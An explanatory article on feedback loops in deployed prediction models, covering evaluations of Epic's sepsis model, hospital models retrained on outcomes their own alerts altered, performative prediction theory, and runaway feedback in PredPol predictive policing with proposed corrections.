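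Counting each patient once also makes a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes look more accurate. A nurse wants to know whether this alert means that the patient is about to develop sepsis. In the four-system study, only 2% to 4% of individual high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports that version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for a period such as eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

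### The meta-analysis and Epic's reply

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined outside tests of Epic's models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. For the sepsis model, they pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65, well below Epic's range. Results differed so much between sites that the average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. The researchers advise hospitals to run a model silently before using it and to budget for continued monitoring.

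In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies were of its first-generation models. It pointed to the four-system validation of its current sepsis model and said it already advises customers to validate and adapt the models locally.

All three sepsis studies tested version 1, so the 0.65 does not measure version 2's performance. But the validation Epic cites also reports many false alarms and large differences between hospitals. The older results still matter for patients at organisations that use version 1. According to Epic's own figures from August 2025, there were more than 100 of these, while 95 organisations used version 2.

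### Whether the alerts help patients

An accurate alert helps only if it leads someone to treat a patient sooner and the earlier treatment improves the outcome. The four-system study was not designed to measure this, and the Massachusetts scores were hidden, so nobody could have benefited from them. The evidence on benefit comes from version 1.

According to Kamran and colleagues, Burgin and colleagues found that patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model. One would expect this result if most of the correct alerts arrive after doctors have decided what to do.

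Cull and colleagues (2023) reported a much better result. After their hospital introduced alerts based on the model, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. But they compared periods before and after the alerts and used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues warn that a campaign against sepsis can lead staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded sepsis patients die before a campaign. Afterwards, 20 of 100 similar patients still die, but staff also record 50 patients with milder sepsis, 2 of whom die. The campaign has saved no lives, but the recorded death rate falls from 20% to 15% and the odds of death fall by 31%.

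Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) avoided this comparison between periods by running a randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department. All 598 patients received standard care, and one group also had a sepsis flag in the record and a message sent to the department's pharmacist. The typical patient in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. This is the best evidence that an early-warning system of this kind can help. But the trial covered only one department, and the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the score, so a hospital that installs the alert alone can't assume it will get the same result.

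A trial large enough to detect a change in deaths would probably need several health systems. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the four-system study died in hospital. By the same standards as the lender's audit, detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 sepsis patients in each group. The four systems had 7,401 in total, but none had more than 2,326. The trial should count deaths among all flagged patients, because an alert can change who receives a diagnosis of sepsis, and this would require an even larger trial.

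## Retraining hospital models on patients they helped to treat

When a hospital retrains a model on patients who recovered because of its alerts, dangerous symptoms start to look harmless in the data.

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a year with the same symptoms. Without early treatment, 40% of them deteriorate, and with it, 20% do. The hospital trains a model on records from before it had alerts, and it alerts staff whenever the model predicts a risk of deterioration above 30%. Staff give early treatment to every patient with an alert and to nobody else. At the end of each year, the hospital retrains the model on that year's records.

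| Year | Predicted risk | Alerts | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | On | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | Off | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | On | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | Off | 400 |

An auditor at the end of year 1 would see a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 20%, a gap usually corrected by retraining. But 40% was the correct risk for untreated patients, which staff need to know when deciding whom to treat. The retrained model stops issuing alerts, the risk returns to 40%, and the next retraining restores the alerts. On average, 300 patients a year deteriorate, compared with 200 if the hospital had not retrained the model.

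Training on all the accumulated records only delays the problem. If the hospital has five years of records from before the alerts, the average rate stays above 30% until the alerts have run for five years, when it reaches 30% and the alerts stop. After that, they switch on and off every year.

In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call a prediction self-negating when the response to it prevents the predicted outcome. Their example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. A high score prompts follow-up care, which keeps the patient from coming back.

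### Simulations on intensive-care records

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the problem with the records of 130,000 patients from a Boston hospital and the Mount Sinai system in New York. They trained models on real outcomes, then altered some outcomes to imitate the effect of treatment. For example, if a model correctly flagged a patient who died, they sometimes changed the record to show that the patient survived. They set each model to catch 90% of the patients with the outcome, then measured its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it left unflagged.

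The simulations covered three situations. In the first, a hospital repeatedly retrains a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. In the second, it uses a model to prevent acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, and later trains a new mortality model on the resulting records. In the third, it runs both models at once, so acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition and makes the other prediction out of date.

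| Situation | Measure | Without the model's influence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality model retrained once; 5% of correct warnings prevent a death | Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| New mortality model; 5% of the kidney model's correct warnings work | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| New mortality model; 50% of the kidney model's correct warnings work | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Both models at once; staff act on 75% of correct warnings | Accuracy, kidney injury | 0.45 | 0.33 |
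| Both models at once; staff act on 75% of correct warnings | Accuracy, mortality | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Retraining causes the largest loss. Among 1,000 patients who would survive, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. The decline levelled off after a few rounds. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the ranges from the peer-reviewed version of the study, published the same year. Models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining, and a new mortality model lost 8% to 15%. Two models running together reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

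Another assumption may partly explain why so few prevented deaths did so much damage. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly left unflagged, to represent neglect by staff who trusted a low score. In a unit where 10% of patients die, a model that catches 90% of deaths with a specificity of 0.44 would correctly flag 90 of every 1,000 patients and correctly leave 396 unflagged. Treatment would remove four or five deaths from the record, and neglect would add about four. The added deaths would be among patients who had looked safe, so a model would have to flag many more people to catch 90% of deaths. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining did harm even with little or no neglect, but the figure of 0.27 includes the effect of neglect.

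The kidney example shows how damage can spread to a model that the hospital hasn't built yet. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Preventing 18 of them was enough to cause the drop from 0.63 to 0.58. The AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.86 to 0.83 at most, so an auditor who checked only the AUC might have missed the problem.

### Predictions that come true

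A model's wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicted. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die when treatment would save them, and the doctors offer comfort care instead. The patient dies, the record matches the prediction, and after retraining the model predicts death for more patients like this one.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of retraining with 31,269 intensive-care stays. Their initial model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. When doctors always followed the model, that share kept rising as the researchers updated it. The AUC stayed about the same, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order while flagging more of them. The share of survivors wrongly flagged rose more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Adam and colleagues call this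 a worst-case analysis, since few doctors would follow a model every time.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can harm patients and still rank them well afterwards, and that its measured accuracy can even improve. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 seriously ill patients, half have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. All of them receive treatment, and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours and 30% of those with slow-growing tumours die. A model that scores patients only by tumour type has an AUC of 0.60. Doctors then use the model to decide who is too ill to benefit, and stop treating patients with fast-growing tumours, of whom 80% now die. The AUC rises to 0.75, although 150 more patients die. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the model will predict an 80%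 risk of death for patients with fast-growing tumours and be perfectly calibrated.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found that good calibration both before and after a model's introduction is a bad sign, because it suggests that the model has made no difference. If doctors use the predictions to change treatment, and the treatment affects outcomes, observed outcome rates should move away from the original predictions.

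### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a mathematical framework that covers both kinds of feedback. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model with those settings. In the hospital, D(θ) describes how often patients with given symptoms deteriorate once staff act on the predictions. The performative risk is the average error a model makes on the data its own use produces:

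PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ).

Here *z* is one patient's record and ℓ is the size of the model's error on it. Retraining uses the data produced under the current model, θₜ, to choose the next one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which accounts for the different data each model would produce. The hospital with the 30% threshold has no stable model, because predicting 40% leads to a rate of 20% and predicting 20% leads to a rate of 40%.

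Now suppose there is no threshold, and staff give more treatment the higher the predicted risk. For every extra point of predicted risk, the observed risk falls by half a point:

observed risk = 40% − 0.5 × predicted risk.

From an initial prediction of 40%, repeated retraining produces predictions of 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, which eventually settle at about 26.7%. If staff responded so strongly that the observed risk fell by 1.2 points for every extra point of predicted risk, each swing would be larger than the last.

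Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if changes in the model affect the data only weakly. How weak the effect must be depends on the shape of the error function. In symbols, the condition is

ε < γ/L,

where ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the error function, and L is the fastest its slope can change. For the squared error of a single predicted risk, γ and L are equal. The condition then says that a one-point change in the prediction must move the observed risk by less than one point. With a threshold, raising the prediction from 30% to 31% moves the observed risk by 20 points, so the result gives no guarantee.

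A stable model can still be a bad one, because its predictions match the data it helped to produce, but another model might have produced better data. In the hospital without a threshold, the stable model predicts 26.7%, and 26.7% of patients deteriorate. The optimal model would predict 32.5%, which would prompt more treatment, and only 23.8% would deteriorate. Its prediction would be almost nine points too high, but its average squared error would be slightly lower (0.189 against 0.196) because rarer outcomes are easier to predict.

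The gap between stable and optimal models is small when the model has little influence. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the gap can also be large, and they develop methods that search for the optimal model directly.

Even an optimal model may be bad for patients, because performative risk measures prediction error, not deaths. Suppose every patient in some group dies if doctors withdraw treatment, and doctors withdraw it whenever the model predicts certain death. If the model predicts certain death for everyone in the group, its predictions are always correct. The model is then both stable and optimal, though many of these patients could have lived with treatment.

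### When the model's influence is strong

The 2020 result leaves open what happens when a model has a large influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, approaches this by dividing the average outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the model and a part that does:

average outcome = *s* + β × prediction.

The stable signal *s* is the 40% untreated risk in the hospital example, and β is −0.5. Hardt adds a penalty δ that discourages large predictions during training. Each retraining then gives

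new prediction = (*s* + β × old prediction) ÷ (1 + δ),

and unless the first prediction happens to be right already, the predictions settle down exactly when |β| < 1 + δ. Developers can therefore make retraining settle however strong the model's influence is, by choosing a large enough penalty. The penalty distorts the size of the predictions, but if β is the same for everyone, patients with a larger stable signal still get higher scores.

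Hardt also shows how to undo the distortion by comparing three successive models. With no penalty, the hospital's first three predictions were 40%, 20% and 30%. The prediction fell by 20 points and then rose by 10, so β is 10 ÷ (−20) = −0.5. The untreated risk, which the hospital needs, is then 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 40%. The hospital can calculate this without withholding treatment from anyone.

This works only if staff respond in the way the formula assumes. With a threshold, the predictions were 40%, 20% and 40%, and the same calculation wrongly gives β = −1 and an untreated risk of 60%. Hardt notes that the comparison also needs further assumptions if the response changes over time, as it might when doctors lose trust in the alerts.

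The stable model can also rank patients in the wrong order, because treatment helps some more than others. Suppose one group has an untreated risk of 40% and responds very well to treatment (β = −0.8), while another has an untreated risk of 30% and hardly responds (β = −0.1). Without a penalty, the stable predictions are 22% for the first group and 27% for the second. A hospital that used these predictions to assign a limited number of nurses would send them to the second group, which has a lower untreated risk and less to gain from treatment. Hardt's results are mathematical, so someone would still need to test how well they describe a real hospital.

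### Stopping retraining

If a hospital stops retraining its model, the model gradually becomes less accurate as patients and treatments change. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, a model left unchanged after 1997 did better than one updated on distorted records, but much worse than one updated on clean records. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports that retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893 in a six-year simulation of emergency departments. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep its model up to date if it can find out what would have happened without the alerts.

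### A random group without alerts

The most direct way to find out is to withhold some alerts at random. If the hospital in the first example withheld one alert in ten, about 40 of the 100 patients without an alert (40%) would deteriorate, compared with 180 of the 900 with one (20%). The hospital would learn both the untreated risk and the effect of the alerts.

About 20 extra patients a year deteriorate as a result, far fewer than the average of 100 extra a year when the model is retrained without such a group. But a group of 100 patients gives only a rough estimate of the rate of bad outcomes, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 50%. That might be enough to check a model's calibration, but 40 bad outcomes a year are too few to train a new model with dozens of inputs.

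Patients without alerts would still receive ordinary care, and doctors would notice some of the danger themselves. These patients' outcomes therefore show the risk under ordinary care, which is usually more relevant to the decision than the risk with no treatment.

Hiding every score during a trial period, as the Massachusetts hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model, also produces clean data, but it can't show how accurate the model will be once doctors respond to its scores. *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions* acknowledges this limitation in its plan for a similar test in heart failure. A hospital would also need to repeat the trial period as its patients and treatments changed.

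### The ethical objection

The obvious objection is that the hospital deliberately keeps a warning about a patient from the doctor, even though it has a treatment that would help. The patients who lose out are often too ill to consent, and they get little in return because the better model mostly helps people who arrive later.

How serious this is depends on how much the hospital already knows about whether its alerts help. In the invented example, early treatment certainly halves the risk. Real hospitals are often unsure whether their alerts help, and false alarms can distract staff or lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Under that uncertainty, withholding some alerts at random is much like any other clinical trial, and the hospital should seek the same ethical review and set rules for stopping early. Once a trial has shown a clear benefit, a permanent group without alerts is very hard to defend.

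A hospital can also reduce the harm by introducing the alerts across wards in a random order, so that some patients go without only while the system is being installed. Or it could withhold alerts only from patients just above the threshold, who have less to lose. If treatment halves everyone's risk, a patient at 32% loses 16 percentage points of protection, while one at 80% loses 40. But the hospital then learns nothing new about its sickest patients, for whom a false "low risk" would do the most damage.

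Adam and colleagues also argue that clinics would not accept random decisions even if these solved the feedback problem, because doctors might stop trusting a system that treats two similar patients differently. Telling staff about the random group in advance might help, though they might then watch those patients more closely and weaken the comparison.

### Recording treatment and estimating its effect

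A hospital that won't withhold alerts can record which patients were treated because of an alert and try to correct for that treatment. In *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Mount Sinai's press release about the 2023 study, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking everyone affected by a model's predictions.

Records alone don't solve the problem. Vaid and colleagues tried adding an input that marked patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and also tried dropping those patients from the training data. Neither method fully restored the models' performance. Adam and colleagues had better results from dropping every patient the model had flagged. In their simulation, only flagged patients could have distorted outcomes, whereas the neglected patients in the other study were unflagged and would have stayed in the data. Dropping patients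 also removes useful training data. The hospital in the first example would have no new records to train on for anyone with those symptoms, because it treated them all.

The alternative is to keep the treated patients in the training data and estimate what would have happened to them without treatment. If 20% of them deteriorate and treatment halves the risk, their risk without treatment is 20% ÷ 0.5 = 40%. But if the hospital believes that treatment cuts the risk by only a quarter, it will calculate 20% ÷ 0.75 = 27%, and the alerts will stop. In this example, the alerts continue only if the hospital estimates that treatment cuts the risk by more than a third.

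That estimate is difficult to get from ordinary records, because doctors treat the patients who look worst. Suppose they treat 500 patients, cutting their risk from 56% to 28%, and leave 500 others untreated, whose risk is 24%. Comparing 28% with 24% suggests that the treatment does harm. Analysts can adjust for how sick each patient was, or give more weight to untreated patients of the kinds doctors usually treat, but neither method works if doctors acted on something the hospital didn't record. Randomised trials of the treatment itself are a better source, where they exist.

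With a good estimate of the treatment effect, the hospital can train its model to predict what would happen without the alerts. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, retraining leaves such a model essentially unchanged, so the alerts would stay on. But the model doesn't minimise performative risk, and an ordinary audit would still find that it predicts a rate of 40% where the actual rate is 20%. The hospital would instead have to compare the model's predictions with estimated untreated outcomes, so an error in the estimated treatment effect would distort both the audit and the model.

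### Judging the policy

A hospital can also compare patient outcomes under different policies and worry less about whether each prediction was right. In the first example, the predictions are wrong by 20 percentage points every year whether or not the hospital retrains the model. An auditor who looked only at the size of the calibration error therefore could not tell that retraining harms an average of 100 extra patients a year.

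The hospital could compare the policies fairly by randomly assigning patients to the old model or the retrained one. This partly avoids the ethical objection, because each patient gets alerts from one of the two models and the hospital doesn't yet know which is better. By the same standards as the lender's audit, detecting the difference between 30% and 20% would take about 290 patients in each group. Assigning whole wards would require more patients, since those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

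Such a comparison shows which policy is better but not why, and it takes time. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, warns that a randomised trial typically lasts a year or more, by which time developers may have replaced the model. A hospital can reduce this problem by testing a rule for updating the model, such as "retrain every year on patients without alerts", instead of a single version. It could first simulate the rule on its own records. According to ACP Internist, the researchers behind the 2023 study advise every site that adopts a model to do this. In the first example, a simulation that included the effect of treatment would have revealed the alternating alerts before any patient missed treatment.

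## Predictive policing: when patrols decide what data is collected

Police often learn of a crime only if a resident reports it or an officer is nearby, whereas a hospital usually learns what happened to its patients whether or not a model raised an alert. If a police department uses its crime records to decide where to patrol, then adds what the patrols find to the same records, an area can look dangerous mainly because police keep going there. PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur, is the best-studied example.

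### How PredPol made its forecasts

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, reports that almost sixty US cities used PredPol by 2015. The software divides a city into boxes 500 feet on each side and estimates the risk of crime in each box for every shift. It uses only the type, time and place of past incidents. Its method comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Similarly, a burglar who succeeds on one street may soon return.

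Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the expected rate of crime in box *r* at time *t*:

λᵣ(*t*) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ)).

Here μᵣ is the box's background rate, and the sum is over past incidents in the box, which occurred at times *t*ᵢ. Each incident is expected to lead to θ further ones, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1. A burglary today raises the rate by 0.03, to 0.05 a day. Ten days later the increase has shrunk to about 0.011. Officers receive a map of the boxes with the highest rates and patrol those boxes when they have time.

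The formula counts recorded incidents, which may not match the crimes that took place. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites an objection to the earthquake analogy: police patrols are not everywhere, unlike seismographs, which pick up an earthquake wherever it happens.

Ensign and colleagues therefore separate reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. Most recorded crimes are reported incidents. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene report about 6%. Drug possession is different because it rarely has a victim who would call the police.

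### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit, tested PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's drug crime records from 2010. For comparison, they estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city.

Police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than elsewhere, although estimated drug use was spread much more evenly, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The predictive policing algorithm would mostly have sent officers back to the areas with many arrests, and it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

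So far, the algorithm had only repeated a bias in its starting data. When Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find additional drug crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it increasingly favoured those places. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* argues that this would happen even if the starting records were representative. It also answers the criticism that people may not use or sell drugs near home, where the survey-based estimates placed them. About 65% of the Oakland incidents involved possession, which HRDAG considers more likely than dealing to happen close to home.

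PredPol's stronger reply was that it did not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests in its predictions (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*). The Oakland study therefore shows what the algorithm would do with such data, not what it did in any city.

### Two areas with the same crime rate

Ensign and colleagues used a simpler model to explain the runaway feedback loop. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

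Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged, so we can ignore them. The first new ball is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn has two red balls and one black, so the second new ball is red with probability 2/3. The chance of two new red balls is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two new black balls is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

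This pattern continues, so after 100 discoveries every number of new red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The long-run estimate of A's share of crime is a random number between 0 and 1, although the true share is one half.

If the urn starts with *n*ₐ red and *n*ᵦ black balls, the long-run estimate is a random draw from a Beta(*n*ₐ, *n*ᵦ) distribution, whose average is *n*ₐ/(*n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ). With 60 old records from A and 40 from B, the estimate averages 60% and will nearly always settle between 50% and 70%. More starting data in the same proportions would narrow the range around 60%, not the true 50%. An officer who tossed a coin each day to choose the area would eventually learn that the two areas were the same.

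### A small difference in crime

Now suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B finds one 11% of the time. If *x* is the current share of red balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is

0.10*x* ÷ [0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*)].

This chance is 47.6% when *x* is 50%, and 28.0% when *x* has fallen to 30%. It is always a little lower than *x* between the two extremes, so new discoveries keep pulling A's share down. The share can hold steady only at 0% or 100%, and any slight drop from 100% grows. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share approaches zero, so in the long run all patrols go to B, which has only 52% of the crime.

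The proof describes what happens over unlimited time, and the drift is extremely slow when two areas are this similar. If each area starts with 100 records, it would take roughly 135,000 visits to bring A's share from 50% down to 40%. A larger difference in crime speeds this up, and so does discarding old records, because each new incident then makes up more of the data. Discarding records also adds a version of the hot stove effect, in which the officer never returns to A after its last record expires and so never finds out whether crime there has risen.

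### Adding residents' reports

Residents report crimes in both areas every day, wherever the officer is. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 20% in B, so that A should get a third of the patrols. Suppose also that residents report crime at these same rates, and that the model gives reports and discoveries equal weight. The estimate settles when A's share of the urn equals its share of new records:

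*x* = 0.10(1 + *x*) ÷ [0.10(1 + *x*) + 0.20(2 − *x*)].

In the term (1 + *x*), the 1 stands for reports, which arrive with or without a visit, and the *x* stands for discoveries, which require one. The matching term for B is 1 + (1 − *x*), or 2 − *x*. The solution is *x* = 2 − √3, or about 27%.

Area A therefore gets 27% of the patrols instead of the correct 33%. Without the reports, it would end up with none. Reports keep A in the data even when no officer goes there, but discoveries still skew the data towards whichever area police visit more.

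If officers discovered only 6% of all recorded incidents, A would get about 32.5% of the patrols, very close to the right share. In this model, the loop is therefore mainly a danger for offences that police find themselves. Ensign and colleagues point out that the error is also small when the two areas have similar crime rates, but a department has little use for predictions in that case.

### Correcting for where patrols went

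Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, with the original crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B. The officer will discover about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The records make A look about eight times as dangerous, although B has slightly more crime.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit the area. The department drops 90% of A's incidents, which leaves 9, and 10% of B's, which leaves 9.9. The ratio of 9 to 9.9 is the same as the ratio of 10% to 11%. The correction works for any split. If *x* is the share of visits to A, the expected number of incidents kept is proportional to

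0.10 × *x* × (1 − *x*) for A, and 0.11 × (1 − *x*) × *x* for B.

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) appears in both, so it cancels when we compare the areas. After each discovery, the officer draws a second ball from the urn and adds a new ball only if the two drawn balls have different colours.

This correction throws away 82 of the 101 incidents. Inverse-probability weighting keeps them all and divides each area's count by the probability of a visit there. Area A's estimate is 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100, and B's is 11 ÷ 0.1 = 110. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952 for samples in which some people are more likely to be chosen than others.

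Neither method can create information about places police rarely see. The officer might by chance have found 8 or 14 crimes in B instead of 11, which would change its weighted estimate to 80 or 140. If police never go to B, the formula divides by zero, and the crime they would have discovered there remains unknown, like how jailed defendants would have behaved if a judge had released them. The department therefore has to keep sending some patrols to every area.

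Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the area with the most drug records (609) to the area with the second most (379), and then to a randomly chosen area with 7. Estimated drug use in the three areas differed far less, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. The table shows the share of patrols that went to the area with the most records. The figures for the mixed data come from solving their equation.

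| | Against the second area | Against the random area |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to estimated drug use | 57% | 61% |
| Urn with discovered incidents only | 100% | 100% |
| Urn with discovered and reported incidents | 60% | 66% |
| Urn with the correction | About 57% | About 61% |

They also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol's own algorithm. Without the correction, its allocation of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right shares. The corrected allocation still fluctuated, but around the right shares.

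Because the correction only filters the incoming data, a department could use it without seeing the vendor's code. The department would need to record which incidents officers discovered themselves and how likely a patrol was to be in the area.

### The loop in ordinary crime maps

A department that stops using predictive software may still have the feedback loop, because analysts draw ordinary hot-spot maps from the same records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with two such maps, one based on a month of data and the other on a year. The study simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any of it.

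All three methods concentrated patrols over time. On average, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the patrols sent to Black and White neighbourhoods. By the last day, however, the one-year map detected the most crime in six settings.

Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster and might become worse in a longer run. Their results are mixed on this point, since the racial gap in patrols grew fastest with the one-month map in five settings. In some settings the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland, so a city can't assume that its loop will harm the same groups as another city's. The simulation treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all its crime, so it could not detect errors caused by crimes missing from the records.

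### When residents report unevenly

In the urn model, residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. Akpinar and colleagues used a survey from Bogotá to test what happens when reporting rates differ. The share of victims who had reported the crime to police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

Researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, then trained a model similar to PredPol's on only the reported crimes. Each day the model chose 50 squares, each one kilometre wide, as hot spots. It predicted only 20% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported the crime, but 126% in Kennedy, where 28% did. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy for the model to choose it.

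There is no feedback loop here because the simulated patrols did not affect the data. The correction for discovered incidents would not help either, because it treats residents' reports as reliable.

One remedy is to divide each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. Akpinar and colleagues found that this produced roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong squares. If 100 burglaries took place in a district and residents reported 13 of them, dividing by 0.13 recovers the total but doesn't show which streets the other 87 were in. To find out, the department would need a separate survey for every square.

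The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. US research that Akpinar and colleagues review does not find consistently lower reporting in poor neighbourhoods. In one study, assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender had the highest reporting rate. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that people report more when they see the police as legitimate. If heavy patrols make the police seem less legitimate, residents may report less, making the area look safer than it is.

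A department could at least look for suspicious gaps in its crime data. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. As the paper acknowledges, an unusual pattern doesn't prove that crimes are missing.

### The Los Angeles trial

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests from a randomised trial with real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, as the paper discloses.

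Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol. Either the algorithm or a police analyst, picked at random, had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (*P* = 0.70) or between the algorithm's boxes and the analyst's (*P* = 0.40). About twice as many arrests took place in the algorithm's boxes, but more crime occurred there too. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

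The trial is good evidence that replacing the analyst's map with the algorithm's did not cause a large, immediate change in who was arrested. It does not show that either map was fair, because officers may have made biased arrests under both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and their lack of data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The trial provides even less evidence about a long-run loop. Both maps covered the same division on alternating days, so a burglary that officers recorded on an algorithm day could influence both the algorithm's and the analyst's later choices. A loop would therefore have affected both sides of the comparison. No division took part for more than eight months. Victims usually report the crimes that the trial targeted, and the urn model predicts only a weak loop for such crimes. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes could also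 hide a loop, because extra patrols can raise both numbers.

A better test would assign each whole division to one method for several years. Researchers could then compare patrol locations with a survey of crime victims, which doesn't depend on police records.

### When patrols prevent crime

The urn model also assumes that patrols only discover crime. If patrols prevent it, police will record less crime where they patrol, and the forecasts will shift patrols elsewhere. The prediction is then self-negating, like a hospital alert that leads to successful treatment. In a Pittsburgh trial that Akpinar and colleagues describe, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. The 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests, so they must have had very little effect on arrest records.

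Jabri found signs of both kinds of feedback in a large US jurisdiction that she agreed not to name. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used, which changed the boxes that officers saw. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they weren't.

Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, compared with an average of 9.3. Recorded traffic incidents seem to have increased, though the evidence is weaker. A department that fed traffic incidents back into its forecasts could therefore create a runaway loop, while one that used burglaries might move its patrols away too soon.

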